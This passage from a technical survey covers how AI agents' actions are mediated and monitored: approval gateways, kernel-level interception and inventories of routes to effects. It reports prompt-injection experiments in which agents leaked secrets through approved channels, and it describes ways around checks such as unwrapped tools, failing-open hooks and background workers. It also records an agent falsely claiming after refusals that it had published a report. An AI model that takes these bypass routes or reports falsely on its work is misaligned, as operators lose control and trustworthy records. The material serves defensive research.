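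Wang states that the research version does not provide complete mediation. The program that sends requests holds a shared credential for the service that performs the writes. The service checks that the caller's receipt matches the request but cannot confirm that the gate issued it. The arrangement is therefore only as reliable as the program holding the credential. Wang proposes two remedies but has implemented neither. The first is to give the credential only to a trusted component and close every way around that component. Wang advises operators to test in the deployed system that no such way remains. The second is to have the receiving service verify the approval itself.

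### Approval that the receiver checks

Under this second remedy, the receiving service refuses any request without proof of approval. With passes like Wang's, the service would verify the gateway's signature, compute the fingerprint of the data it received, check the expiry time and make sure nobody had used the number before.

The operator then no longer needs to find every path from the agent to that service. If a forgotten script sends a request, the service rejects it because it has no valid pass. The service can also check facts that may be out of date in a gateway's copy, such as whether an account is still open.

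The main obstacle is that the service has to cooperate. A company can require passes for its own payment system or production database, but not for every public website. Receiver checks therefore cannot enforce a rule against sending data anywhere else, because the servers of most concern would not require a pass. Every entrance to the service, including old versions of its interface and any maintenance tools, must also require a pass, so the search for unmediated routes moves from the agent's machine to the service. If the service runs in several places, those places need a shared record of used numbers.

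The components for this already exist. Wang notes that Biscuit, a format for signed access tokens, can tie a token to the content of one request. Wang measured only the version without verification by the receiver, so the results do not show how much delay that verification would add.

### The approved address and the wrong content

A gateway that receives every request can still approve one it should refuse. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a coding agent whose tasks included uploading a status report to an approved service. In the attack runs, a document or tool result contained a planted instruction, such as one to include a secret in the upload.

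The researchers compared five arrangements. The first had no controls, and the second had a guard that checked each proposed call, including its destination. The third had a sandbox with no network access and read-only protected files. The fourth combined the guard and the sandbox with a mediator, a gateway that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. The fifth added a check on the content of those requests.

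The pilot had seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones, and the larger experiment had 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones. Each task ran twice under each arrangement, for a total of 110 runs in the pilot and 300 in the larger experiment. The researchers counted a run as harmful if a secret reached either of two test servers, or if the agent contacted the unapproved server or changed a protected file. They determined this from the files and the data the servers had received, without relying on the controls' own logs.

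| Arrangement | Pilot: harmful attack runs | Pilot: ordinary runs completed | Larger experiment: harmful attack runs | Larger experiment: ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
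| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also stopped every ordinary task that needed the network. The mediator let all of those tasks make their uploads, but in six attack runs it also delivered a secret to the approved service. Its rule allowed the agent to read the secret and send requests to that service's address, and did not check the contents of the requests.

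In each of those six runs, the mediator intercepted the request before it took effect. It fully covered that route, so closing more paths would have changed nothing. The intended policy forbade sending the secret anywhere, but the rule as written covered only the destination. Checking whether the agent finished its work would not have revealed the problem either, because the agent completed the legitimate task in all 70 of the pilot's attack runs, including the 11 harmful ones.

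These results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Singh and Srinivasa used one locally run model, wrote the tasks and the mediator themselves, and ran each task only twice. The sandbox scored 6 out of 8 in the pilot because a single upload task failed both times. In the arrangements with a sandbox, the harness also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox, so the zeros cannot be attributed to the sandbox alone. Even if the 36 attack runs had been independent, finding no harm in them would only put the rate of harm below about 8% at 95% confidence.

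### What content checks cost

The content check in the table refused any message that contained a line from a registered sensitive file. It did not disrupt ordinary work, but it missed two disclosures in the larger experiment and two more in a separate study of 72 runs.

That separate study also tested a stricter rule, closely resembling Schneider's example, that blocked web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file. None of the six attack runs under this rule was harmful. In the ordinary runs, however, the rule blocked five web requests and five shell commands, most of which were harmless attempts to do the assigned work.

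Another experiment allowed only four exact messages to one address. The mediator rejected both attacks, but it also rejected both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break in a different notation from the one on the list. Singh and Srinivasa then changed the check to ignore harmless formatting differences. In four new runs, the mediator rejected both attacks and delivered both legitimate reports. They designed this version after seeing the failures, and it works for one fixed public message. A status report whose wording changes every day would need a rule about meaning, which is much harder to write.

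A language model can judge messages that no predefined list covers, but it can fail for simple technical reasons. In an 80-run test with a commercial-style scanner and a model as judge, 18 calls reached the judge, which returned no usable verdict on 12 of them. The system failed closed and blocked those 12 calls. When the researchers replayed all 18 with a higher limit on the judge's output length, it returned a block verdict every time, which suggests that the original limit had caused the failures. The two harmful requests that got through with the mediator in place had never reached the judge.

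### What a gateway's record can establish

Because refused requests also pass through the gateway, its log can include attempts that never reach the destination. In the test with four permitted messages, the agent claimed after each of the four refusals that it had published the report, but the dispatch records showed that it had not.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) judges such a log by its action coverage, the share of actions it records, and its record fidelity, the share of the necessary details it preserves for each recorded action. A log that contains 17 of an agent's 20 transmissions, with four of the five necessary details for each, has an action coverage of 0.85 and a record fidelity of 0.8. If the missing detail is always the address, the log cannot establish whether any of the 17 complied with the company's rule. The paper also proves that, in general, a rule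 cannot be checked when every relevant entry lacks the same necessary detail, however many entries there are.

The log must also record the events around an action. An agent might try to send an email, be refused, change the text and get a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final message, an auditor cannot tell whether the email passed at once, a person approved it after a refusal, or the agent reworded it to get past the check.

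Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels, from weakest to strongest. At the first, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows additions. At the third, each entry includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. At the fourth, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. The Agentic Reference Monitor and Microsoft's toolkit both use hash chains. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the operator should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

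Nian and colleagues reported that checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan, Su and Zhao gave the same figure for Aegis, so the two measurements may not be independent.

A gateway's record of permission does not prove that the action happened. Wang killed a process after the gate had committed its receipt but before the write began. The receipt survived, but the service had no record of the write. Conversely, a service can complete a payment but its reply can get lost. If the gateway then logs a failure and the agent tries again with a new approval, the customer may pay twice. To find out what happened, the operator has to compare the gateway's log with the service's records.

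## Interception by the operating system

A gateway misses anything the agent sends by another path, and a check in the harness misses what a script does after it starts. A check in the operating system can cover both, because every program on the machine depends on the operating system to reach files and the network.

### From a shell command to a system call

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. It requests these operations through system calls. Each call specifies an operation and its arguments, such as a file path or a network address. The kernel carries out the operation or returns an error.

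Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs a script that sends a debugging file to an unapproved address:

1. The harness receives a shell command that contains only the script's name. It makes system calls to create a new process and run the shell in it.
2. The shell starts the script in the same way.
3. The script makes a system call to open the debugging file.
4. The script makes further system calls to connect to the address and send the data.

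The harness's telemetry ends at step 1. A check on system calls also runs at steps 2 to 4, and the address appears at step 4 no matter who wrote the script. The kernel tracks which process started which, so a monitor can apply a rule only to processes that descend from the agent.

In the earlier example, 17 of the agent's 20 transmissions went through the HTTP tool. A check on connections would cover all 20 if the process running the HTTP tool is in the monitored group. One connection can carry several messages, but this check evaluates the destination once rather than evaluating each message.

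System calls are also far more numerous than tool calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that, on average, had to decide on 28,167 file, program and network requests per coding task.

### What each mechanism governs

Linux allows such a check in several places. Some of them use eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first verifies that each program will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't.

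| Mechanism | What it governs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network namespace | Which networks a group of processes can reach. If the group has only the loopback interface, the machine's connection to itself, no outside address is reachable | Files, local communication between programs, shared memory |
| eBPF hooks on connections | The destination of each connection or separately addressed message | The same channels, and the content of messages to permitted destinations |
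| seccomp, a system-call filter | Which system calls a process may make. The filter can also pass a call to another program for a decision | Calls that the filter allows |
| Landlock | File operations by path, for example allowing writes only beneath one directory | Operations and paths that the rules do not restrict |
| Security-module hooks | Operations such as opening a file or running a program, at the point where the kernel is about to perform them | Operations that have no hook or no rule |

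A network namespace with no outside route is too strict by itself to implement the rule about one approved address, because it would also block the status report. The company could add a single route to a gateway or use an eBPF hook that permits only one destination. Landlock would not enforce the rule, but it could stop the agent's programs from changing the files that configure the check.

### Reporting an event or refusing it

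Tracing reports that an event has happened, while mediation holds an operation until a check allows or denies it. eBPF supports both, so an operator cannot tell from the description "eBPF-based" whether a monitor can prevent anything.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules for agents in the kernel, either before or after an operation. A "block" rule uses a security-module hook to refuse the operation in advance, while a "kill" rule uses a tracing point to end the process after the operation. Killing the process prevents further steps but does not restore a file the operation has already deleted.

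Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer, which can refuse system calls, with an earlier system, AgentSentinel. AgentSentinel records events and kills the process if a language model judges them harmful. Of 340 attacks, 33.8% succeeded against AgentSentinel and 10.6% against AgentBouncer. In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process after all the damage was done, and in 37 more it intervened after some of the damage was done. One attack used a tool that performed the software patch check it advertised but also deleted a system file. AgentSentinel's model correctly flagged the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

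Timing explains only part of the difference. AgentSentinel's model had no access to the web address or content of a request, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in two. AgentSentinel also recorded no event when a program killed an unrelated process, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

### SoundGate's ladder

SoundGate, the admission check described earlier, works only if every tool requests permission from it. Khan describes several ways to ensure this, starting with the weakest.

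| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping each tool | Programmers' discipline | Tools that programmers have wrapped | Any tool they forget |
| Code scanner | Best-effort analysis | Direct calls to listed tools outside the wrapper | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside third-party libraries |
| Loopback-only network namespace | The kernel's routing | All network traffic out of the confined process | Files, local communication, shared memory |
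| eBPF hooks on connections | The kernel, at each call | Connections and separately addressed messages to anywhere but SoundGate | Files, local communication, shared memory |
| seccomp, with Landlock for file paths | The kernel, at each call | File writes, local communication, shared memory | Channels that the operator leaves out of the profile |

Khan recommends the eBPF hooks where the kernel supports them, because they do not require a separate network layout. The namespace suits an agent that can work in full network isolation. Relying on wrappers and the scanner alone is for machines where kernel enforcement is unavailable.

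Khan repeated the SoundGate tests for five Python frameworks inside loopback-only namespaces. SoundGate prevented the same failures as before, and the kernel blocked an outside connection from a tool that Khan had deliberately left unwrapped. In another test, an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without a seccomp profile and failed with one.

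A profile that refuses every file write would make many tools useless, so Khan also tested a Landlock rule that allowed writes only inside one working directory. The kernel permitted an approved write there and refused two writes elsewhere. Before this test, the program confirmed that Landlock was active by granting no permissions and checking that a write failed.

These small demonstrations use scripted programs in place of language models. They show that the mechanisms work as described, but a real deployment could still leave a process outside the confined group.

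If confinement lets a tool reach only SoundGate, the tool cannot send even an approved message itself, so a component outside the confinement has to send it, as a gateway does.

### Why a forgotten wrapper causes an error

Kernel enforcement turns a forgotten wrapper into what Khan calls an availability bug instead of a silent safety hole. If a system relies on wrappers alone, a tool that developers forgot to wrap sends its message unnoticed. Under kernel enforcement, the tool's connection fails with an error such as "network is unreachable" or "operation not permitted", and the developers have a broken tool to investigate.

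The error appears only when the tool first runs, so a mistake in a rarely used tool may stay hidden for months, though no message leaves in that time. If the tool catches network errors and carries on, nobody may notice the failure, but the message is still blocked. A greater risk is that a developer fixes the error by adding the tool's destination to the permitted list, which reopens the unmediated route the kernel had closed.

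### System events without their purpose

The main objection to checking at this level is that a system call shows what a program is doing but not why. Joos and Pradel note that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to a numeric address on port 443, usually with encrypted content. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that system-level monitoring also cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious program.

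Tool calls are easier to interpret than file operations and network connections because they have names and labelled arguments. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) concludes that only some rules about tools can be expressed as rules about files and connections. The tests of gateways showed that forbidden content can still reach a correctly identified destination.

The ActPlane study gives an idea of how many rules this affects. The researchers extracted 1,361 rules for agents from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects:

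- 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or communication.
- 38% concerned the contents of files.
- 29% concerned a single event, such as running a particular command.
- 16% depended on several events, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history.

ActPlane is meant to enforce the last two groups, which contain 607 rules (45% of the total). Many rules are also too vague to enforce as written. Of the 1,127 rules in the last three groups, only 26% named every command and path they referred to. For most of the others, someone would have to check the project to learn, for example, which command runs "the tests".

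### AgentBouncer adds the task description

AgentBouncer supplies the missing context by showing a language model what the agent is supposed to be doing. When a program started by one of the agent's tools makes a system call that could affect files, programs or the network, AgentBouncer handles it as follows:

1. A seccomp filter suspends the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container where the tools run.
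2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier ruling on the same request during this task.
3. If there is none, it consults a fixed profile of 60 kinds of permitted request, such as running standard system programs.
4. If the profile does not cover the request, AgentBouncer checks whether an earlier ruling allowed everything in the directory concerned.
5. If the request is still undecided, a language model receives it along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. The model judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. The less clear the need, the more certain the model must be of its safety.
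6. The kernel performs the operation or returns a permission error. When the tool finishes, AgentBouncer tells the agent what the model refused.

A connection request contains too little information for this judgement. AgentBouncer therefore allows connections only to the machine itself and to a proxy that decrypts web traffic. The proxy then submits each request's full web address and content for judgement.

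The fixed profile decided 96.7% of requests and the stored rulings decided another 3.3%, leaving the model an average of 7.8 decisions per task. Joos and Pradel calculate that without these shortcuts the model would need 25.5 hours per task instead of 25 seconds.

The AgentBouncer evaluation used 340 attacks, which combined each of 85 harmful goals with four methods: an instruction planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a software project that ran harmful code during testing. The success rate was 99.4% without a defence and 10.6% (36 attacks) with AgentBouncer.

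When the researchers removed the language model and refused everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its ordinary tasks, down from 73% with the model. The fixed rules were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the model was useful because it let legitimate work through.

Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that was not clearly harmful in itself, such as reading a potentially sensitive file. Others exploited the limits of the context given to the model. In one category, the attack wrote malicious code into a shell startup file. The model received the file's path but not the code, and five of 20 attempts succeeded.

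The added context can also mislead. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of cases when the attacker could plant text in the task description and in 7.1% when the attacker could not. AgentBouncer's interception is mandatory, but some of its decisions depend partly on the agent's stated reason for a tool call, which is also a voluntary report.

### Kairos waits for more evidence

Some actions look harmless until their consequences appear. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits a change. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would block useful work.

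Kairos runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and holds doubtful effects at the boundary. File changes go into a temporary copy of the working directory, which looks real to the agent. A request that would change something on another server can wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A request that fetches information needs a decision before it is sent, because the agent cannot continue without the answer.

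Kairos blocks effects that an explicit rule in a written policy forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient of a message, came from a trusted source and the destination is cleared to receive the data. It holds everything else until a person or a second language model reviews it together with the events that followed. In the example, the agent's next commit runs the new script, which tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the transmission under the policy, and the reviewer, who now has evidence of the script's purpose, discards the script.

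On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, files and other material, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defence. A version that refused every doubtful effect instead of holding it was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. An attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

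Holding effects disrupts an agent's work more when later steps depend on them. On open-ended tasks containing attacks, the agent completed 37.1% of its assigned work under Kairos, compared with 55.5% reported for an agent without a defence.

The benchmarks use simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that converted each tool call into an event. The policy could use the tool's name and labelled arguments, which real file operations and connections would lack. The benchmarks therefore did not test the virtual machine's boundary or show how well Kairos would judge real system events.

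The boundary also has an exception for traffic to the company that runs the agent's model. Kairos logs this traffic but does not check it, on the assumption that the company is trustworthy.

### AgentSight reads the model's messages

AgentSight uses the messages between an agent and its model to identify the purpose of the agent's actions. eBPF probes copy these messages before an encryption library encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Other probes record events such as program starts, file openings and connections.

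AgentSight then links messages to events using three clues. The process must descend from the agent, the event should follow the model's message within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a file name, address or command in the message may reappear in a system call. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's goal.

In one test, an agent building a program followed a link to a web page with a hidden instruction. It then sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified a likely attack. But AgentSight only traces actions and doesn't block them, so the agent had already sent the file.

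Zheng and colleagues present three case studies of AgentSight but give no detection rate. Hempel and colleagues add that AgentSight relies on probes for a particular encryption library to read encrypted traffic. If an agent uses another library, AgentSight may record the system events without the messages that explain them.

### Do tool-call checks miss half of all violations?

ActPlane is the source of a claim that checks on tool calls "miss half" of an agent's violations. The wording comes from the title of a blog post, *ActPlane and the OS-Level Policy Gap*, but the paper reports a higher figure. Three tool-call checks detected 34% to 40% of 114 violations, so they missed 60% to 66%. ActPlane detected 77.2%. In one place, the post also mistakenly gives 34–40% as the share of violations that such checks cannot observe, rather than the share they detected.

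The researchers had an agent produce the 114 recorded violations for the test. They chose 38 of the 607 rules that ActPlane could in principle enforce. For each rule, the agent generated two sessions that followed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one put the action in a script, and one hid it in a file with an apparently harmless purpose.

Two thirds of the violations were therefore indirect by design. A check that caught every direct violation and nothing else would have scored 33%, close to the actual results. If nine in ten violations in ordinary use were direct, the same check would catch 90%. The experiment is good evidence that tool-call checks miss indirect actions, but it does not measure how often real agents take them.

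ActPlane detects indirect actions by attaching labels to processes and files. For example, a program that reads a password file acquires a label. It passes the label to the programs it starts and the files it writes, and a rule can block any connection from a labelled process. This extends Schneider's rule against sending after reading to a whole tree of programs. The agent can add stricter rules but cannot change those loaded before it starts.

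A language model translates the written rules into this form, at about three cents each in the researchers' test. Some translations were too narrow and missed violations. After one round of corrections, detection rose to 94.7%, but the researchers measured this on the same recordings that had exposed the mistakes.

ActPlane also explains each refusal, for example by telling the agent to run the tests first. With explanations, the agent eventually complied in 86 of the 114 violation sessions. A version that returned only a generic denial detected almost as many violations, but the agent complied in only 27 sessions.

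### Races and missing hooks

A decision to allow or block a system call can become outdated before the call runs, just as a harness's check on a file path can. If a monitor outside the kernel reads the path from a program's memory, the program may change it before the operation runs. ActPlane's "block" rules avoid this by using security-module hooks, which run when the kernel is about to act.

Stored rulings create the same problem over a longer period. AgentBouncer might allow a script to run and then reuse that ruling after someone has changed the script. Joos and Pradel note that the altered script would still need new rulings to delete a file or contact a server. In their tests, stored rulings wrongly allowed access in two of the 340 attacks.

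A kernel check covers only the interfaces it is attached to. Newer versions of Linux include io_uring, which lets programs submit operations in batches instead of making a separate system call for each. Khan reports that on some kernels these operations go through the same connection hooks, and advises blocking io_uring with seccomp on any kernel where they do not. An operator therefore has to repeat the coverage tests after a kernel update.

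Other effects happen outside the monitored machine or container. Another test of ActPlane used 361 workplace tasks, 106 of which ended unsafely without it. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the other 28 involved a change inside a separate service, such as a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these cases but no hook inside the service.

### Overhead and wrongful refusals

| System | Added time | Wrongful refusals |
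|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | 79% per coding task, from 60 to 108 seconds | 3.42% of ordinary tool calls had at least one, and 0.25% failed as a result |
| Kairos | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per network request, plus the reviewer's time | One in the ordinary AgentDojo runs |
| AgentSight | 2.9% on average over three tasks | None, since it cannot refuse; no false-alarm rate |
| ActPlane | 1.9% on a replayed agent session; up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel | 18 of 76 compliant sessions |

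Interception itself takes little time, and most of AgentBouncer's delay comes from waiting for its language model. ActPlane's figures come from runs that triggered no rules, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

The rates of wrongful refusal are not directly comparable because they count different things. Many of AgentBouncer's wrongful refusals did no harm. In the attack runs, 79% of its wrongful refusals involved a file that common commands read to look up user names. When AgentBouncer refused access, the commands showed numbers instead of names and kept running.

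ActPlane's rate of 24% is much higher, but it comes from compliant sessions that the researchers had designed to come close to breaking a rule. The three tool-call checks did worse on the same sessions, with 24 to 28 wrongful interventions. In the workplace tests, ActPlane intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it.

Overly broad translations of the written rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrongful interventions. Yet the version without explanations made only one wrongful intervention. This may mean that agents abandoned permitted work because the explanations wrongly described it as a rule violation.

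## Listing every route from the agent to an effect

Checks in the harness, at a gateway and in the operating system each cover only some of the routes to an effect. To find out whether a combination of checks is enough, an operator can list the routes before deployment and test the checks against the list. Anyone with the list can then verify a claim of complete mediation, although this won't detect gaps in routes the list omits.

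### What to list

The list, or inventory, has four parts:

- the effects in scope, which come from the rule rather than from the agent's tools;
- the components that can cause each effect, including services and scheduled jobs that nobody thinks of as part of the agent;
- the credentials that each component needs, and every place that holds a copy of them;
- the calls, messages and shared files through which one component can make another act.

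Starting from the effect and working backwards is safer than starting from the agent's tools. An operator who starts from the tools will list what they are for and may miss an export job that also sends files. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) also recommend finding the point where each kind of effect becomes permanent, which they call a sink, and tracing back to every entry point through which an agent could request that effect.

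The operator may leave out a connection if the agent cannot get the credentials to use it. For example, a component's connection to a payment provider does not matter if the component has no key and the agent cannot get one elsewhere. When in doubt, the operator should include the connection, because an unnecessary one causes at worst a false alarm, while a missing one can hide an unmediated route.

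### Removing the checks from the graph

The operator can draw the inventory as a directed graph. It has a node for each component, shared file and effect, and an arrow wherever one node can make another act or pass data to it. Some of the nodes are checks. Mediation is complete, relative to the inventory, if every path from the agent to an effect in scope passes through a check. A short procedure tests this:

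1. Delete the check nodes and every arrow that touches them.
2. Start at the agent, follow the remaining arrows and mark each node reached.
3. If no effect has a mark, mediation is complete. If one has, the path leading to it is an unmediated route.

A computer needs to follow each arrow only once, so the test is fast even for thousands of nodes.

In the running example, suppose that the operating system lets the coding agent's processes reach the network only through one gateway, the network boundary. With the model and harness drawn as a single node, the graph has three paths:

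- agent → HTTP tool → network boundary → outside server
- agent → shell → network boundary → outside server
- agent → shell → script → network boundary → outside server

If the only check is a hook on the HTTP tool, deleting that node leaves the second and third paths open. If the check is at the network boundary, deleting that node breaks all three.

Now suppose the machine also runs a background worker that uploads files from a shared folder every night. A settings file in the folder specifies the address. The machine starts the worker, not the agent, so the restriction on the agent's processes does not apply to it and it connects to the network directly. The agent can write to the folder from the shell, which creates a fourth path:

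- agent → shell → shared folder → worker → outside server

This path avoids the boundary, so the claim of complete mediation fails, although nobody has changed the agent, the boundary or the rule.

| Location of the check | Background worker present? | Paths still open |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP tool | No | Shell; script |
| Network boundary | No | None |
| Network boundary | Yes | Shared folder and worker |
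| Network boundary and worker | Yes | None |

The company could add a check to the worker, route the worker's traffic through the boundary, or delete an arrow by taking away the agent's write access to the folder. After any of these changes, it should run the test again.

### Which nodes count as checks

The procedure gives a misleading result if the operator defines a check too loosely. Hooks on the HTTP tool and the shell would together cut all of the first three paths, but the shell hook does not capture what the script sends. For the rule about the approved address, a node should therefore count as a check only if every transmission passes through it separately and it can read the destination.

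If a check fails open, the graph needs an extra arrow that goes around it. Codex CLI, for example, carries on when a hook crashes, so a call can reach the HTTP tool without a decision from the hook. Deleting the hook from the graph then no longer breaks even the first route.

Nor does the graph show whether the check applies the right rule, which was the weakness in the gateway tests.

### Tying the result to a version

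The test applies only to the system the graph describes, and software changes often. Zhu and Wang address this with a "surface witness", a record that ties the result to one version of the inventory. They developed it for agents that can produce the same effect through several interfaces. For example, an agent might share a document through a graphical window, a command line or an API (an interface for programs).

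The witness contains the name and version number of the deployment's profile, along with fingerprints of the graph, the list of routes, the checks, the code that interprets requests and the code that carries them out. A verifier accepts it only if all the fingerprints match the current profile, every route record is well formed, and every path from an entry point to its sink passes through a check.

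Each approval also includes these fingerprints. If a developer adds a command or replaces a check, the operator has to issue a new version of the profile, and approvals given under the old version stop working. An approval is also valid for only one route, so an agent that gets permission through the graphical window cannot use it on the command line, because the two may fill in different default settings.

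Zhu and Wang built a reference profile with 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. Each route is a chain of six nodes. The routes share only one node, the check, so the graph has 60 × 5 + 1 = 301 nodes. The validator first confirms that each entry point leads to its effect, then removes the check and confirms that no entry point still does. Without the first step, a route with an arrow missing from the graph would pass because it never led to its effect.

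To test the validator, the researchers made 24 faulty profiles, each with one error. Five lacked a route and five had an extra path around the check. The validator rejected all 24. It detected the missing routes because it requires a route for every pairing of effect and interface, but it would not detect a sixth interface that nobody had listed.

They also ran 1,732 scripted scenarios through simplified versions of the protocol. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 576 of them (33%), while one policy applied to all five interfaces did so in 1,440 (83%). Most of the remaining cases involved outdated approvals or approvals that the agent tried to use on another route. The researchers chose the mix of scenarios, so the percentages show which cases each design can handle, not how often those cases arise. The code and recorded runs are private, so outsiders cannot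 repeat the tests.

Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly. It also cannot cover an unrestricted shell, because nobody can specify in advance what an arbitrary command will do. They advise operators to replace shell access with a fixed set of well-defined operations or leave it outside the profile. In the running example, a company that left the shell outside the profile would have no guarantee for two of the three original routes.

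### Families of effects

An operator who does not know what to look for can use the checklist in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which covers seven families of effects. It accompanies a gate that checks whether text from untrusted sources has improperly determined part of an action. For each family, the checklist gives the operations that must pass through the gate, what the gate examines, and a way around the gate that the operator should confirm is closed.

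| Family | Operations to route through the gate | What the gate examines | Way around it to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing, deleting, moving and generating files | Path, operation and resulting change | Direct file calls and helper programs |
| Shell and processes | Commands assembled by trusted code | Purpose, working directory, and access to files, network and processes | Raw command text from untrusted sources |
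| Network and APIs | Requests to an endpoint or recipient | Operation, account and endpoint | Other client programs |
| Code repository | Patches, branches, pull requests and workflow changes | Permitted paths, starting version and exact changes | An approved patch reused on another version |
| Memory | Storing, retrieving and summarising information | Origin, age and permitted destination | Unlabelled or outdated entries |
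| Other agents and bots | Delegated tasks | Recipient, task and permissions | Copied text that another agent treats as an instruction |
| Packages and CI | Changes to dependencies, workflows and install scripts | Package source, privileges and exact effect | Side effects of install scripts and workflows |

In continuous integration (CI), a server automatically builds and tests code after each change. The CI row shows a route missing from the earlier graph. If the coding agent edits a workflow file, the immediate effect is an ordinary file write, but the CI server may later run the new instructions with its own credentials and network access. This path has the same structure as the one through the background worker. An inventory should therefore include an arrow from any file the agent can change to any program that acts on the file's contents.

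The seven families are representative rather than exhaustive. For example, databases have no row, although Santos-Grueiro elsewhere treats database commands as capable of causing effects.

Even a careful author makes mistakes in this kind of list. An audit of the paper's own policies, which cover 24 sinks with 149 data fields, produced 18 findings, nine of them serious. In some cases, the policy omitted content that could change a system's behaviour. The final audit found nothing that blocked use of the policies. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got through the gate, but Santos-Grueiro stresses that this result applies only to effects routed through the gate.

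### Missing checks in the Linux kernel

Static analysis of source code can supply part of the inventory. It examines a program without running it, so it can cover branches that a test might never reach. Researchers used it to look for missing security checks long before there were AI agents.

The Linux Security Modules framework provides the kernel hooks that ActPlane uses for its blocking rules. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) notes that such hooks have advantages in security and speed over a check at the system-call entrance. However, it is harder to show that they cover every sensitive operation, because they are scattered through the code.

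*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) treats this as a type-matching problem. The CQUAL tool attaches labels to the types of variables in a program. An object such as an open file starts with the label "unchecked", and passing a hook changes the label to "checked". Functions that perform sensitive operations accept only checked objects. If an unchecked object can reach one of these functions, CQUAL reports an error, much as a compiler does when a program supplies text where it needs a number.

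With additional GCC-based analysis, the researchers could verify complete mediation of operations on important kernel data structures. They also found several potential vulnerabilities and demonstrated that an attacker could exploit one of them. Observing the kernel while it runs instead can find missing hooks only in the operations that the test programs trigger.

A check that finds no unmediated routes holds only for the version of the system that was checked. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, warn that later kernel changes may accidentally open security holes. The same applies to an agent's harness, which may change every week.

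### Analysing an agent's tools

SoundGate's code scanner, or linter, is much simpler. It has a list of functions that cause effects and flags any direct call to them outside the wrapper. If `send_message` is on the list and a developer calls it directly, the linter reports the line.

The linter misses calls whose target the program chooses while running. A program might read a function's name from a settings file, look the function up and call it, so that `send_message` never appears at the point of the call. The linter also doesn't check the code of third-party libraries. If a library function named `sync_report` sends data over the network, the linter reports nothing because `sync_report` isn't on its list. Khan claims only that the linter makes accidental bypasses less likely.

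*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) presents an analyser for tools written in the programming language Rust. It starts at the function that runs when a model calls the tool, follows the flow of data through the code, and lists every file or network operation that the function could reach.

In one example, a tool's description says that it writes text to a file, but the researchers had added code that also sent usage statistics over the network. The analyser listed both effects. An operator who built an inventory from tool descriptions would have missed the network transmission.

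Static analysis cannot determine which file the tool will write to, because the model supplies the path during the run, so it must treat every file as a possible target. The researchers therefore ask the tool's developer to put each effect inside a small sandbox that checks the actual path or address against a policy sent with the call. A second pass of the analyser confirms that every effect is inside a sandbox and that the tool's code cannot alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

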